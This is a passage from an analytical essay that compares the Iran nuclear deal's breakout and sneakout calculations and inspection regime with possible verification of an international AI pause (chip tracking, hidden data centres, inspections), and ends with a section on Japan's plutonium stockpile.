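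By a rough calculation using Nephew's installation rate, if Iran had added 500 stored IR-1s a month from the first day, at 1 SWU each, breakout would have taken a little over seven months instead of ten. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) also gives seven months if Iran brought back its 1,000 stored IR-2ms, a more capable model. A three-month breakout would have required, on average, more than three times the permitted capacity from the start, so Kuperman overstated how much the stored machines would shorten breakout.

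Graham Allison and Gary Samore made a weaker reply in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, writing that inspectors would immediately catch Iran if it tried to reinstall the centrifuges. They no doubt would, but Kuperman pointed out in a Belfer Center rejoinder that he had been discussing an open breakout, in which Iran no longer cares about being detected. The one-year standard was supposed to measure the time left after detection.

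Nephew thought destroying the spare centrifuges would be the worst option. Iran would have demanded a factory to replace centrifuges as they wore out, and a legal factory would have made it harder to spot parts going to a secret plant. The negotiators gave up some breakout time at Natanz for a better chance of noticing cheating elsewhere.

### Why the cap was so low

Enriching uranium to the 3.67 percent limit takes more than half the work of enriching it to 90 percent. The next table applies the same formula, with the same tails, to the uranium needed for one significant quantity.

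| Enrichment level | Uranium needed for one bomb (kg) | SWU already done | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,900 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 750 | 3,190 | 64% |
| 20% | 127 | 4,520 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 | 4,890 | 98% |
| 90% | 28 | 5,020 | 100% |

Most of the effort goes into the early stages because there is more material to process. Reaching 3.67 percent requires processing nearly seven tonnes of natural uranium, of which more than six tonnes end up as tails. By 60 percent, only 42 kg are left. A plant that took a year to enrich natural uranium to 90 percent, working at a steady rate, would spend more than seven months reaching 3.67 percent and nine days going from 60 to 90 percent.

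Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was a little over two months. Iran had 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas, enough for several bombs after further enrichment, so it could skip the first 64 percent of the enrichment work. About 9,900 of its centrifuges were enriching uranium, and at 1 SWU each per year they could have done the rest in that time. The deal removed nearly all of the head start from the stockpile, which probably mattered as much as the cut in centrifuges.

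### From a year to less than a week

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. By February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* put breakout at 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6). Breakout time had fallen by less than a comparison with the original twelve months suggests, because the institute had always been less optimistic than the U.S. government about the stored centrifuges.

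From then on, there was little dispute about Iran's breakout time. In March 2022 a State Department official said that Iran might need as little as one week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* estimates that Iran could produce enough for one bomb in less than a week and enough for seven in three weeks.

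Albright and colleagues estimated in November 2024 that Iran would have needed five and a half months to break out starting from natural uranium, a month and a half starting from uranium enriched to just under 5 percent, and a week or less using its 60 percent stock. Better and more numerous centrifuges had therefore cut the time roughly in half, and the enriched stockpile accounted for the rest of the reduction.

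A new deal could remove the stockpile, but Iran would keep what it has learned. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that even a full return to the 2015 limits would have left breakout below a year, because Iranian engineers now had experience with more advanced machines. *Coming Up Short* estimates that breakout under those limits would take four to five months. In 2025 Iran was installing about six groups of centrifuges a month, compared with the two the essay assumes for 2015, and each new machine did about six times the work of an IR-1. If Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, breakout would still take only six or seven months, provided that Iran had enough machines hidden away or could make them quickly, though nobody outside Iran knows whether it does.

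### What the year left out

Critics complained that the headline figure ignored the time needed to turn the uranium into a bomb.

Iran's estimated breakout time fell roughly fiftyfold between 2015 and 2022, but the estimated time to a weapon hardly changed. In 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence thought that the steps other than enrichment would take Iran a year and could run alongside it, so a weapon was about a year away. In April 2022 a State Department official still gave about a year for those steps, although enrichment might by then take a week. The following year General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, without explaining the assumptions behind that estimate.

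Breakout time was a poor measure of how close Iran was to a bomb, but a reasonable measure of how much warning other governments would get. Inspectors can watch an enrichment plant, and the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that a state can more easily hide the later work. When enrichment took a year, other governments would have had most of that year to see what was coming. Once it took a week, they had to rely on spies for nearly all of their warning.

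The one-year standard also measured only one route to a bomb, a race at Natanz. American officials long thought that Iran would more probably use a secret plant, and the count of 5,060 centrifuges doesn't measure that risk.

A second complaint was that one bomb's worth of material made no military sense as the threshold. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) dismisses that amount as not much of an achievement. Nephew largely agreed. A state with a single crude device invites attack and has nothing to retaliate with afterwards. At the permitted capacity, Iran would have needed about 22 months to make enough material for two bombs, so the one-bomb standard was cautious in 2015. Ten years later, the choice between one bomb and two made little difference, because Iran could make enough for almost ten in a month, according to Albright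 and colleagues' estimate.

The one-year standard was a judgement about how slowly governments respond, rounded to a number people would remember. Nothing in the enrichment formula requires twelve months. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council, later wrote that the aim was to allow enough time "to generate an international response". Heinonen and Henderson expected it to take several months just to establish a violation, after which officials would have to convince their own leaders and then other governments. A year fits that account reasonably well, but so would nine months or fifteen. A State Department official also told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had helped with "selling it politically".

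### Limits that ran out

The deal's expiry dates did the most political damage, and Barack Obama contributed to it. Defending the outline on American radio in April 2015, he said that a more relevant fear was years 13 to 15, when advanced centrifuges might shrink breakout "almost down to zero". John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, was among those who seized on the remark, as BTPM (2015) reported. A State Department spokeswoman then explained that Obama had meant a world with no deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the transcript in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, which shows that the interviewer had raised the deal's expiry just before Obama made the remark.

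The parties kept Iran's plans for those years in a confidential document, which the Associated Press obtained in 2016. From year 11, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 more advanced centrifuges, reaching about 12,500 SWU a year by the end of year 13. Dividing the same 4,160 SWU by that capacity gives a breakout time of four months, which is also the Institute for Science and International Security's estimate. Because the document was secret, the Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, had wrongly told its readers that Iran's overall capacity would stay the same in years 11 to 13.

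Obama's main reply was that Iran's breakout time was already only two or three months, so a deal that held it at a year for a decade was a clear gain even if it later shrank again. The 300 kg limit would also last until year 15, and some inspections much longer. This is a good argument for signing the deal, but it leaves open what would happen in year 16. Obama was betting that by then Iran would be easier to trust or at least to monitor.

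### A breakout standard for AI

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, one writer proposed in an online essay that governments should design an AI pause in the same way. They would set the limit below the most capable system that is still safe, low enough that a skilled and well-funded team starting from the permitted models and chips would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous one. The writer counts an AI as dangerous if it can keep improving itself without people or can help somebody carry out a biological attack.

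An AI pause could involve similar trade-offs. A pause that allowed a stronger model but fewer chips might have the same breakout time as one that allowed a weaker model and more chips. If somebody leaked a better training method, the authority in charge could restore the breakout time by ordering the destruction of the best permitted model.

Part of the case rests on the claim that the JCPOA broke down for reasons largely unrelated to this design. That claim is partly right. The limits produced the calculated breakout time for as long as Iran observed them, and the IAEA verified the first excesses only in July 2019, more than a year after the American withdrawal. But Trump said he left because the deal did not stop Iran's drive for a weapon, according to the Middle East Forum's *Ahead of Trump Admin–Iran Talks, New Report Says Iran Nuclear Threat Rises*. Critics could argue this partly because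 the deal let Iran keep enriching and set end dates for the limits. Permanent limits would have been easier to defend in Washington, but Iran might well have refused them.

The deal also had unequal consequences depending on who left it. Any of the powers could bring back UN sanctions by complaining of serious non-performance, since the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If the United States reimposed its own sanctions, Iran's remedy, by design, was to stop honouring its limits. An American withdrawal would therefore shorten the breakout time that the deal was meant to lengthen.

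### Does only AI speed up?

The writer argues that AI needs a longer breakout standard than uranium because AI progress is nonlinear. Every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work, the writer says, but each better AI model helps build the next, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way takes less time than going from 60 to 80.

The first half of this is true of quantity, since a second bomb's worth of uranium takes as much work as the first. It is false of enrichment level, which is the closer parallel to an AI capability threshold, because going from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 2 percent of the work. Correcting the mistake strengthens the proposal, because the negotiators already knew that the last step would be quick and set the cap at 3.67 percent partly for that reason.

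Enrichment and AI development can speed up for different reasons. Enrichment gets quicker because there is less material left to process, and a formula gives the exact amount. Enriched uranium does not improve the centrifuges, whereas AI can improve the process that produces it, and there is no agreed formula for how much.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives one possible answer by modeling the period between an AI that automates the engineering of machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that research becomes ten times as productive over this period for the same computing power. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. Part of this acceleration comes from growth in computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. If computing power were frozen, as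 it might be under a strict pause, the second half would still take only about a quarter of the time. The model shows that even moderate feedback makes a high cap much riskier than it looks, though it doesn't prove that AI progress will speed up this sharply, because the tenfold figure is an assumption.

Gan's model also shows why a pause would have to limit chips as well as AI models. A country six months behind the leader would at first need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. Two years into the pause, if everyone's computing power had kept growing, it would need less than six months.

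### What could replace the SWU

The JCPOA estimate of breakout time subtracts the enrichment work already done on the permitted uranium from the work a bomb requires, then divides the result by the yearly capacity of the permitted centrifuges. An AI version would subtract the operations that existing models save from the operations needed to build the forbidden system, then divide by the operations that a party's chips can perform in a year.

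The Iran deal offers a usable model for limiting capacity, which is the easy part. Its confidential plan used separative work units (SWU) to convert between types of centrifuge. If inspectors rated the IR-4 at 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could have 3,500 of them, and if they rated it at 5 or more, only 2,500, with a new adjustment every eight months. An AI agreement could rate chips by measured performance in much the same way, but it should avoid the plan's loophole. The permitted number stopped falling above 5 SWU, so Iran would have gained capacity by improving its centrifuges further.

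The work required is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium enrichment. The figure of 5,000 SWU was right in 2015 and still is, because it follows from the physics of mixtures. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a dangerous AI, which is why Scher and colleagues set their training limit so low.

A party with 16,000 H100 chips running at full capacity would need two years to perform the 10²⁷ operations used earlier as an illustration. If the number of operations required kept falling by a factor of three each year, the same two-year standard would allow only about 5,300 chips a year later and 1,800 the year after that. A ban on algorithm research might slow the fall, but a country that had decided to break out would ignore the ban. If its methods improved at that rate during the breakout, and each improvement applied to all the remaining work, a breakout projected on the first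 day to take three years would take about 16 months.

Disagreement over breakout estimates is a better reason for a wide margin than the one about linearity. The essay's reasoning is that it is safer to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one and get four months. With uranium, reasonable people estimated anywhere from seven and a half to fifteen months for the same 5,060 centrifuges, a factor of two. For AI, a margin of a factor of three may be too small.

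Existing models would shorten a breakout by saving work, and they are harder to eliminate than enriched uranium. Iran could sell its surplus uranium abroad or dilute it, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A trained model is a file, so its owner can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy, and no authority can recall a model that anyone has been free to download. The writer accepts that a pause can't push the starting point back beyond the best open models, which the essay places six to eight months behind the leading ones. The writer also guesses that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace. Destroying every leading model would therefore produce a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months, and reaching the upper end of the target would also require deep cuts in chips.

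Governments could replace some of this guesswork with trials. They could give a team an old model, a fixed number of chips and today's published methods, and time how long the team takes to match a newer model whose abilities are known. Repeating the trial every few months would show how fast the requirement is falling and how much the old model helps. The trials would only measure steps that somebody has already taken, and the step to a forbidden system might be easier or harder. Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium either, but the negotiators had a formula for estimating how long that would take.

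## Secret routes: sneakout in Iran and covert AI training

The one-year standard covered only a breakout at Natanz, and many analysts expected Iran to cheat elsewhere. In 2007, US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably use covert sites to make highly enriched uranium for a weapon (estimate reprinted in Treverton 2013, *CIA Support to Policymakers*).

Foreign Policy's *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (2015) argues that inspectors would almost certainly catch a dash for a bomb at a declared plant quickly, whereas a small secret centrifuge plant is hard to find. Iran also had a record of trying to hide enrichment, having failed to declare three of its four enrichment sites in the way IAEA rules required.

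The historical record is more mixed. A Washington Institute paper agreed that a dash at declared sites was probably not the most likely route, but noted that Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had all made weapons material at known sites. Pakistan and South Africa were outside the NPT at the time, though, so they had less reason to hide their production.

Guarding the declared sites also affects whether a government that wants to cheat does so there or in secret. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that whether a government hides its programme or races openly depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. A deal that monitored only Natanz would have made a secret plant look better by comparison.

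Iran's conduct after 2019 was closest to another scenario, "creep out," a Brandeis University brief's term for gradually expanding enrichment at declared plants while inspectors watch.

Breakout estimates count only declared centrifuges, so they are of little use for judging a secret plant. Speed also matters less when a plant is secret. A plant that takes three years to make enough uranium for one bomb is too slow for breakout, but it is good enough for sneakout if it stays hidden that long.

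The uranium limits mattered for both routes because a secret plant can be smaller if it starts with more enriched uranium. If each centrifuge does 1 SWU a year, a plant making one bomb's worth a year would need about 5,000 centrifuges by the enrichment formula if it started from natural uranium, about 1,800 if it started at 3.67 percent, and only about 130 if it started at 60 percent. This is why the 60 percent uranium that inspectors have been unable to account for since 2025 is so worrying.

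### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

In August 2002, a dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Ten years earlier, IAEA inspectors had visited every Iranian site they chose and reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful use. American agencies later estimated that Iran had worked on enrichment in secret for nearly two decades.

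That is very late measured from the start of the programme but early measured from the first output, because the main plant at Natanz began enriching only in February 2007. The rules then required Iran to disclose a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived, as Treverton explains, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a breach. The IAEA's finding against Iran in June 2003 was that it had failed to report nuclear material and the places where it had stored and processed that material.

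Governments found Fordow, the plant inside a mountain near Qom, in a different way. According to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, the CIA noticed in 2006 that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. Something important appeared to be going on there, but analysts could not tell what, and some warned that it might be a decoy. American, British and French intelligence agencies pooled their information, but the Americans did not reach high confidence that it was a nuclear site until 2009.

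Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that others knew. Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced the discovery four days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) records that inspectors who visited in October found room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011.

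Detection therefore took about three years from the first sign and came two years before the plant was due to run. The governments had that margin because a plant inside a mountain takes years to build. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Summary of Report* concludes that the site began as part of Iran's earlier weapons programme, and that Western intelligence and the IAEA apparently did not know this until the seizure of an Iranian archive in 2018.

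An American official quoted in MPR News' *US, UK, French heads demand Iran nuke site opened* (2009) said Fordow was about the right size for one or two bombs a year. In a year, 3,000 of Iran's basic centrifuges would have made only about 0.6 of a bomb's worth from natural uranium, but about 1.6 from uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent. The official's figure makes sense only if Fordow was meant to finish enriching uranium from another plant. This is consistent with the archive, which shows that the original plan was for the site to take uranium from about 3 percent to weapons grade.

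Outsiders found Natanz and Fordow, but we can't tell from those discoveries how many other plants, if any, they missed. In 2009, the IAEA wrote that Fordow reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants under construction.

### Watching the whole supply chain

With this history in mind, negotiators were shaping their demands to prevent a secret plant, according to Reuters' *Big powers aim to tackle any Iran bomb sneakout risk* (2014). At the time, inspectors could visit only declared sites. Nephew's *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program* describes the negotiators' solution, which was to monitor the things a secret plant would need.

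A secret plant would first need uranium. The IAEA was to track all the uranium ore concentrate that Iran mined or bought until it reached the declared conversion plant at Esfahan, where Iran turns it into gas. If some went missing on the way, the totals would not match. Cheating undetected would therefore require a secret source of ore and a secret conversion plant.

Inspectors would monitor stored centrifuges for 15 years. They would also keep an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, the thin-walled parts that spin, and watch the equipment that makes them, so building a centrifuge from unlisted parts would require a secret workshop.

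Iran might have bought what it could not make, so the deal set up a procurement channel. Every import of nuclear equipment, or of civilian goods with nuclear uses, had to go through it. This made intelligence agencies' work easier, because an unapproved purchase of these goods was a violation whatever its purpose. Otherwise, an agency that spotted Iran buying suitable equipment would have had to work out what it was for, and Iran could have offered an innocent explanation.

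The deal also brought back the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. The IAEA's members devised it because inspectors had missed so much of Iraq's weapons programme. Iran had followed the protocol for about two years from late 2003 but never ratified it.

Together these measures would force a cheating state to copy most of the nuclear industry in secret, which Nephew calls costly, complicated and detectable. Obama made much the same argument, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections*. War on the Rocks' *How the Iran Deal Could Complicate U.S. Efforts* was more sceptical, arguing that the deal might help far less against covert plants than against declared ones. The sceptics have a point about anything Iran hid before 2015, because checking an inventory cannot reveal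 parts that were never listed in it.

### Twenty-four days

If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it first had to give its reasons and ask Iran to explain, and this step had no deadline. Once the IAEA formally requested access, it had 14 days to settle the matter with Iran. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to advise what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to comply. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together have outvoted Iran, Russia and China.

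Critics had wanted access "anytime, anywhere". Olli Heinonen warned that Iran could clean up a site in less than 24 days, and cited the Kalaye Electric workshop, which Iran had completely renovated in 2003 after inspectors asked to visit. Nephew replies that Iran had about six months between when the workshop was publicly named and when inspectors took the first samples, and that they still found traces of enriched uranium. Uranium particles can stay detectable for years.

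Nephew's position is the stronger one for sites that handled uranium, but it is weaker for weapon design, which may involve no nuclear material. Instant access also would not have helped inspectors choose where to go. They cannot search every building in Iran, as Foreign Policy points out, so they need leads, and much of the supply-chain monitoring was meant to provide them.

### Adding up the chances

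Suppose others watch five links of a secret programme: uranium, conversion, centrifuge parts, imports and the plant itself. Each link has some chance p of giving the programme away. If the chances are independent, the overall chance of detection is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If each of the five links has an independent 30 percent chance of exposing the programme, a figure invented for illustration, the programme stays hidden with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Others therefore detect it about 83 percent of the time, even though any single link would probably not expose it.

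That result depends largely on the links being independent. If all five warnings come from the same spy, the overall chance of detection is 30 percent, the same as for one link. In a less extreme case, there might be an even chance that the cheat has found out how others are watching. If it has, each link catches it 5 percent of the time, and if not, 55 percent. Each link still catches the cheat 30 percent of the time on average, but the overall chance of detection falls from 83 to 60 percent.

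A cheating state that can skip links is even less likely to be caught. If it already had hidden uranium and centrifuges, it might face two links instead of five, and the chance of detection would drop to 51 percent. A state that bought a finished bomb would skip nearly all the links. Nephew considers both possibilities unlikely for Iran but admits that nobody could ever disprove them.

More links also mean more false alarms. If each link has a 5 percent chance a year of falsely indicating a violation, an honest state has a 23 percent chance of facing at least one false alarm each year. As an example of where this can lead, Nephew recalls that in 2003 the United States treated Iraq's failure to prove that it had no secret programme as evidence that it had one.

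### Hidden data centres

The parties to an AI agreement would have to look for undeclared chips as well as undeclared buildings. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that this part of verification would fail first as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. Their pessimism is more credible because they work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that favours such agreements.

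They start with ownership records. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips. Of the 4.5 million it has not traced to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller firms or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

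Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with training times at full capacity. The limit of 10²⁴ operations comes from MIRI's draft agreement, and 10²⁷ is again only an illustration of how many operations a forbidden system might take to train.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visibility if nobody hides it | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
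|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellites find it reliably | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites mostly find it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | 4 months | 317 years |

The 10 MW line is uncertain because it rests on one image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume at first that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner made a determined effort to conceal it, they say, nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

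The table also shows a drawback of MIRI's low training limit, which a hundred hidden chips could break in four months without any outward sign. A much higher limit would be easier to police, because only large sites could break it in a reasonable time. For now, the violations that satellites would miss are mostly the less dangerous ones. That would change if the computation needed kept falling threefold a year, because after two years the hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about four months instead of three years.

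Other methods have similar limits. Power records can help identify large sites, since a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at only 335 to 1,325, with 70 percent confidence. They are less useful for small sites, because the same estimate put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also suggest infrared images, because a working data centre stays at a nearly constant temperature all day. They rate satellite methods as highly feasible within a year, but doubt that ordinary images can be used to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

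Satellite images, heat and power records are poor examples of independent checks because all three get weaker as a site shrinks. A small site that escapes one will probably escape the others. Checks that depend on people and paperwork would complement them better. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could work even if a cheat split its work among small clusters. They also suggest collecting information from the suppliers of other data-centre parts. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about whistleblowers, since a smaller site employs fewer people who might talk.

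MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic, and concludes that the methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That could be right, but it depends on how likely the methods are to fail at the same time, and AI has no cases like Natanz or Fordow from which to estimate this.

New chips are much easier to track than those already sold. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the processors for nearly all advanced AI chips. Three companies make the specialized memory these chips need. Inspectors at those plants could monitor chips as the IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium ore. Chips already sold are like uranium mined before the Iran deal, and their number grows every month that governments wait.

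A secret AI project also needs fewer specialized facilities and machines than a secret nuclear one. Uranium has to pass through a conversion plant and thousands of purpose-built centrifuges. Chips need a building, electricity, cooling and network cables, which many industries buy. Without chip records, most of the remaining evidence would look like ordinary construction.

### Declared chips and hidden chips

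A party could also cheat with chips it had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this easier to manage. Inspectors would be on site, with cameras and meters on the power and network lines, and could repeat samples of the declared work to check that the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut. Scher is more cautious, describing the research as early-stage and today's chips as too insecure to produce reliable reports on a state that owns them.

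Breakout time is a sensible measure for declared chips, because even the largest site in the table would need months to reach 10²⁷ operations, and inspectors might notice within days. For hidden chips, detection time matters more. A secret site with a tenth as many chips would need three years to reach that total, which is about how long American intelligence took to be sure about Fordow.

A party could also combine the two routes, as Iran probably originally planned to do at Fordow. It could train a permitted model openly and then continue the training in secret. A hundred hidden chips would exceed MIRI's limit on such further training in 12 days. Good chip accounting would not prevent this unless it covered even small numbers of chips.

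The 24-day rule would be a poor one to copy for AI, because in 24 days a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 200 times the computation that MIRI's draft allows for a single training run. Computation also leaves behind nothing like uranium particles. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model is informative but comes too late to be a warning. An AI agreement would need continuous monitoring at declared sites and access to suspect ones within days.

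### What inspectors would learn

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from a natural tremor, so inspectors would have to visit some sites, but they could also use those visits to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

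Daley expects AI verification to face the same difficulty, and draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A government has to reveal enough to show it is complying, but a rival can use the same information in a later conflict. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. The answers could also expose military work, a company's best methods, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power.

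Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, because AI that can find violations in sparse data can also find secrets in it. A government therefore has to consider what its rival's future systems will infer from records it hands over now. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts access, which raises doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then demand stricter proof, which requires more access. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

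One response is to build systems that disclose only whether a party has complied. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) suggests putting special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and sending its records to a separate facility that both sides have checked. Computers there would check the records against the rules while keeping the contents private. The paper suggests that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI this way within a few years if they made a serious effort. Brazil similarly screens its centrifuges from view while allowing inspectors to check its uranium.

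Daley wants something similar, and also wants the inspected side to be able to see what the system has collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether such a system would work against a determined state. He also proposes that the two sides test equipment together before they negotiate, as scientists did for the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, so an AI version would have to be far quicker.

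These replies deal mainly with declared sites. To find hidden ones, governments would still rely on their own intelligence, and the accuser also has secrets to protect. The United States kept quiet about Fordow for three years, and several governments then gave the IAEA detailed information about the plant's design. A government that accused a rival of running a secret data centre would face the same choice between sharing evidence to convince other countries and protecting its sources.

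## Why Japan's plutonium has been tolerated

Japan publishes the size of its plutonium stockpile every year, so other countries can learn it without intelligence work. At the end of 2025, Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Less than a quarter of it was in Japan. The rest was in Britain and France, where Japanese power companies had sent used fuel for reprocessing.

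| Location | Plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities (8 kg each) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9,911 | 1,240 |
| Britain | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| Total | 44,392 | 5,550 |

Japan could not quickly use its plutonium abroad without British or French help, so its domestic stock matters most for a sudden attempt at a bomb. That stock grew by about 1.3 tonnes in 2025, when reactor fuel made in France reached the Takahama power station. Most of it is mixed oxide (MOX) powder, a blend of plutonium and uranium. A bomb maker would have to separate out the plutonium and turn it into metal, which the IAEA assumes would take one to three weeks. By the measure used for Iran, Japan's breakout time has been close to zero for decades.

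Used fuel in Japan contains another 201 tonnes of plutonium. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan should separate some of it, processing up to 800 tonnes of fuel a year, according to World Energy. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises the operator's current plan, under which 400 tonnes of fuel would yield 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. At that ratio, full capacity would yield about 6.4 tonnes a year, or 800 significant quantities.

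Construction of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant began in 1993, and in August 2024 the operator announced the 27th postponement, partly because regulators wanted a better model of how the ground would behave in an earthquake (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027*, 2024). The operator had planned to finish explaining its design by November 2025 and win approval by March 2026 (Adnkronos, *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant*, 2026), but it didn't finish the explanations until June 2026 (Saitama Shimbun, in Japanese, 2026). Under the January plan, the plant would produce the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in late 2027 or early 2028.

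Rokkasho also has an enrichment plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* puts the capacity of its one working group of centrifuges at 150,000 SWU a year in early 2026, with a goal of 450,000 in 2029. The current capacity is nearly five times what Iran was using in late 2024. At about 5,000 SWU per bomb, it could in principle produce enough highly enriched uranium for about 30 bombs a year, although engineers would first have to rearrange the plant.

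Japan's solid-fuel Epsilon rocket, which first flew in 2013, uses the same kind of propulsion as many long-range missiles. Japan's space agency has also brought capsules back through the atmosphere from asteroids. Engineers would still have to build a warhead that survives re-entry and lands near its target. Motors for an improved Epsilon also exploded in ground tests in 2023 and 2024.

### Months or years

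Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from almost no time to five years. Joe Biden, then American vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". Levite and Dalton give a figure of months. An internal Japanese government study, which the newspaper Sankei Shimbun obtained in 2006, gave three to five years for a prototype warhead, with several hundred engineers and a budget of 200 to 300 billion yen.

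The estimates differ mainly because they assume different projects. An estimate in months is plausible for a crude device if the government uses plutonium Japan already has and gives the work priority over everything else. The 2006 study considered a small warhead and reportedly assumed that Japan would build a new reactor to make plutonium better suited to weapons. Neither estimate is based on experience, because Japan has no known team that has designed a nuclear weapon. Japanese law also restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, so the government would have to change or break it.

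Whether Japan would need a new reactor to build weapons depends on whether plutonium from power stations can be used in them, which has long been disputed. Fuel stays in a power reactor for years, so plutonium-240 builds up alongside the more useful plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Fissile isotopes make up 66 percent of Japan's stock, by the Cabinet Office's figures, whereas weapons-grade plutonium is about 93 percent plutonium-239. Some Japanese officials and nuclear executives have argued that this mix of isotopes makes their plutonium unfit for weapons.

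American weapons experts disagree. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that even a simple design using such plutonium would produce an explosion of one or a few kilotons, and that an advanced nuclear power could make it work about as well as weapons-grade material. The US government also disclosed in 1977 that it had exploded a device made with "reactor-grade" plutonium in 1962. That test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the government never published the plutonium's exact composition and used "reactor-grade" more loosely at the time. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to reactor-grade and weapons-grade plutonium.

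The Americans have the better case on whether a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium would explode, but the Japanese argument is more persuasive about what an army would want, since predictable warheads are easier to plan around. Until 2016 Japan also held 331 kg of research plutonium from Britain, France and the United States, much of it weapons-grade. It shipped this to the United States that year, which removed the most convenient material for a good warhead but left enough reactor-grade plutonium for more than a thousand bombs.

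### How Washington gave its consent

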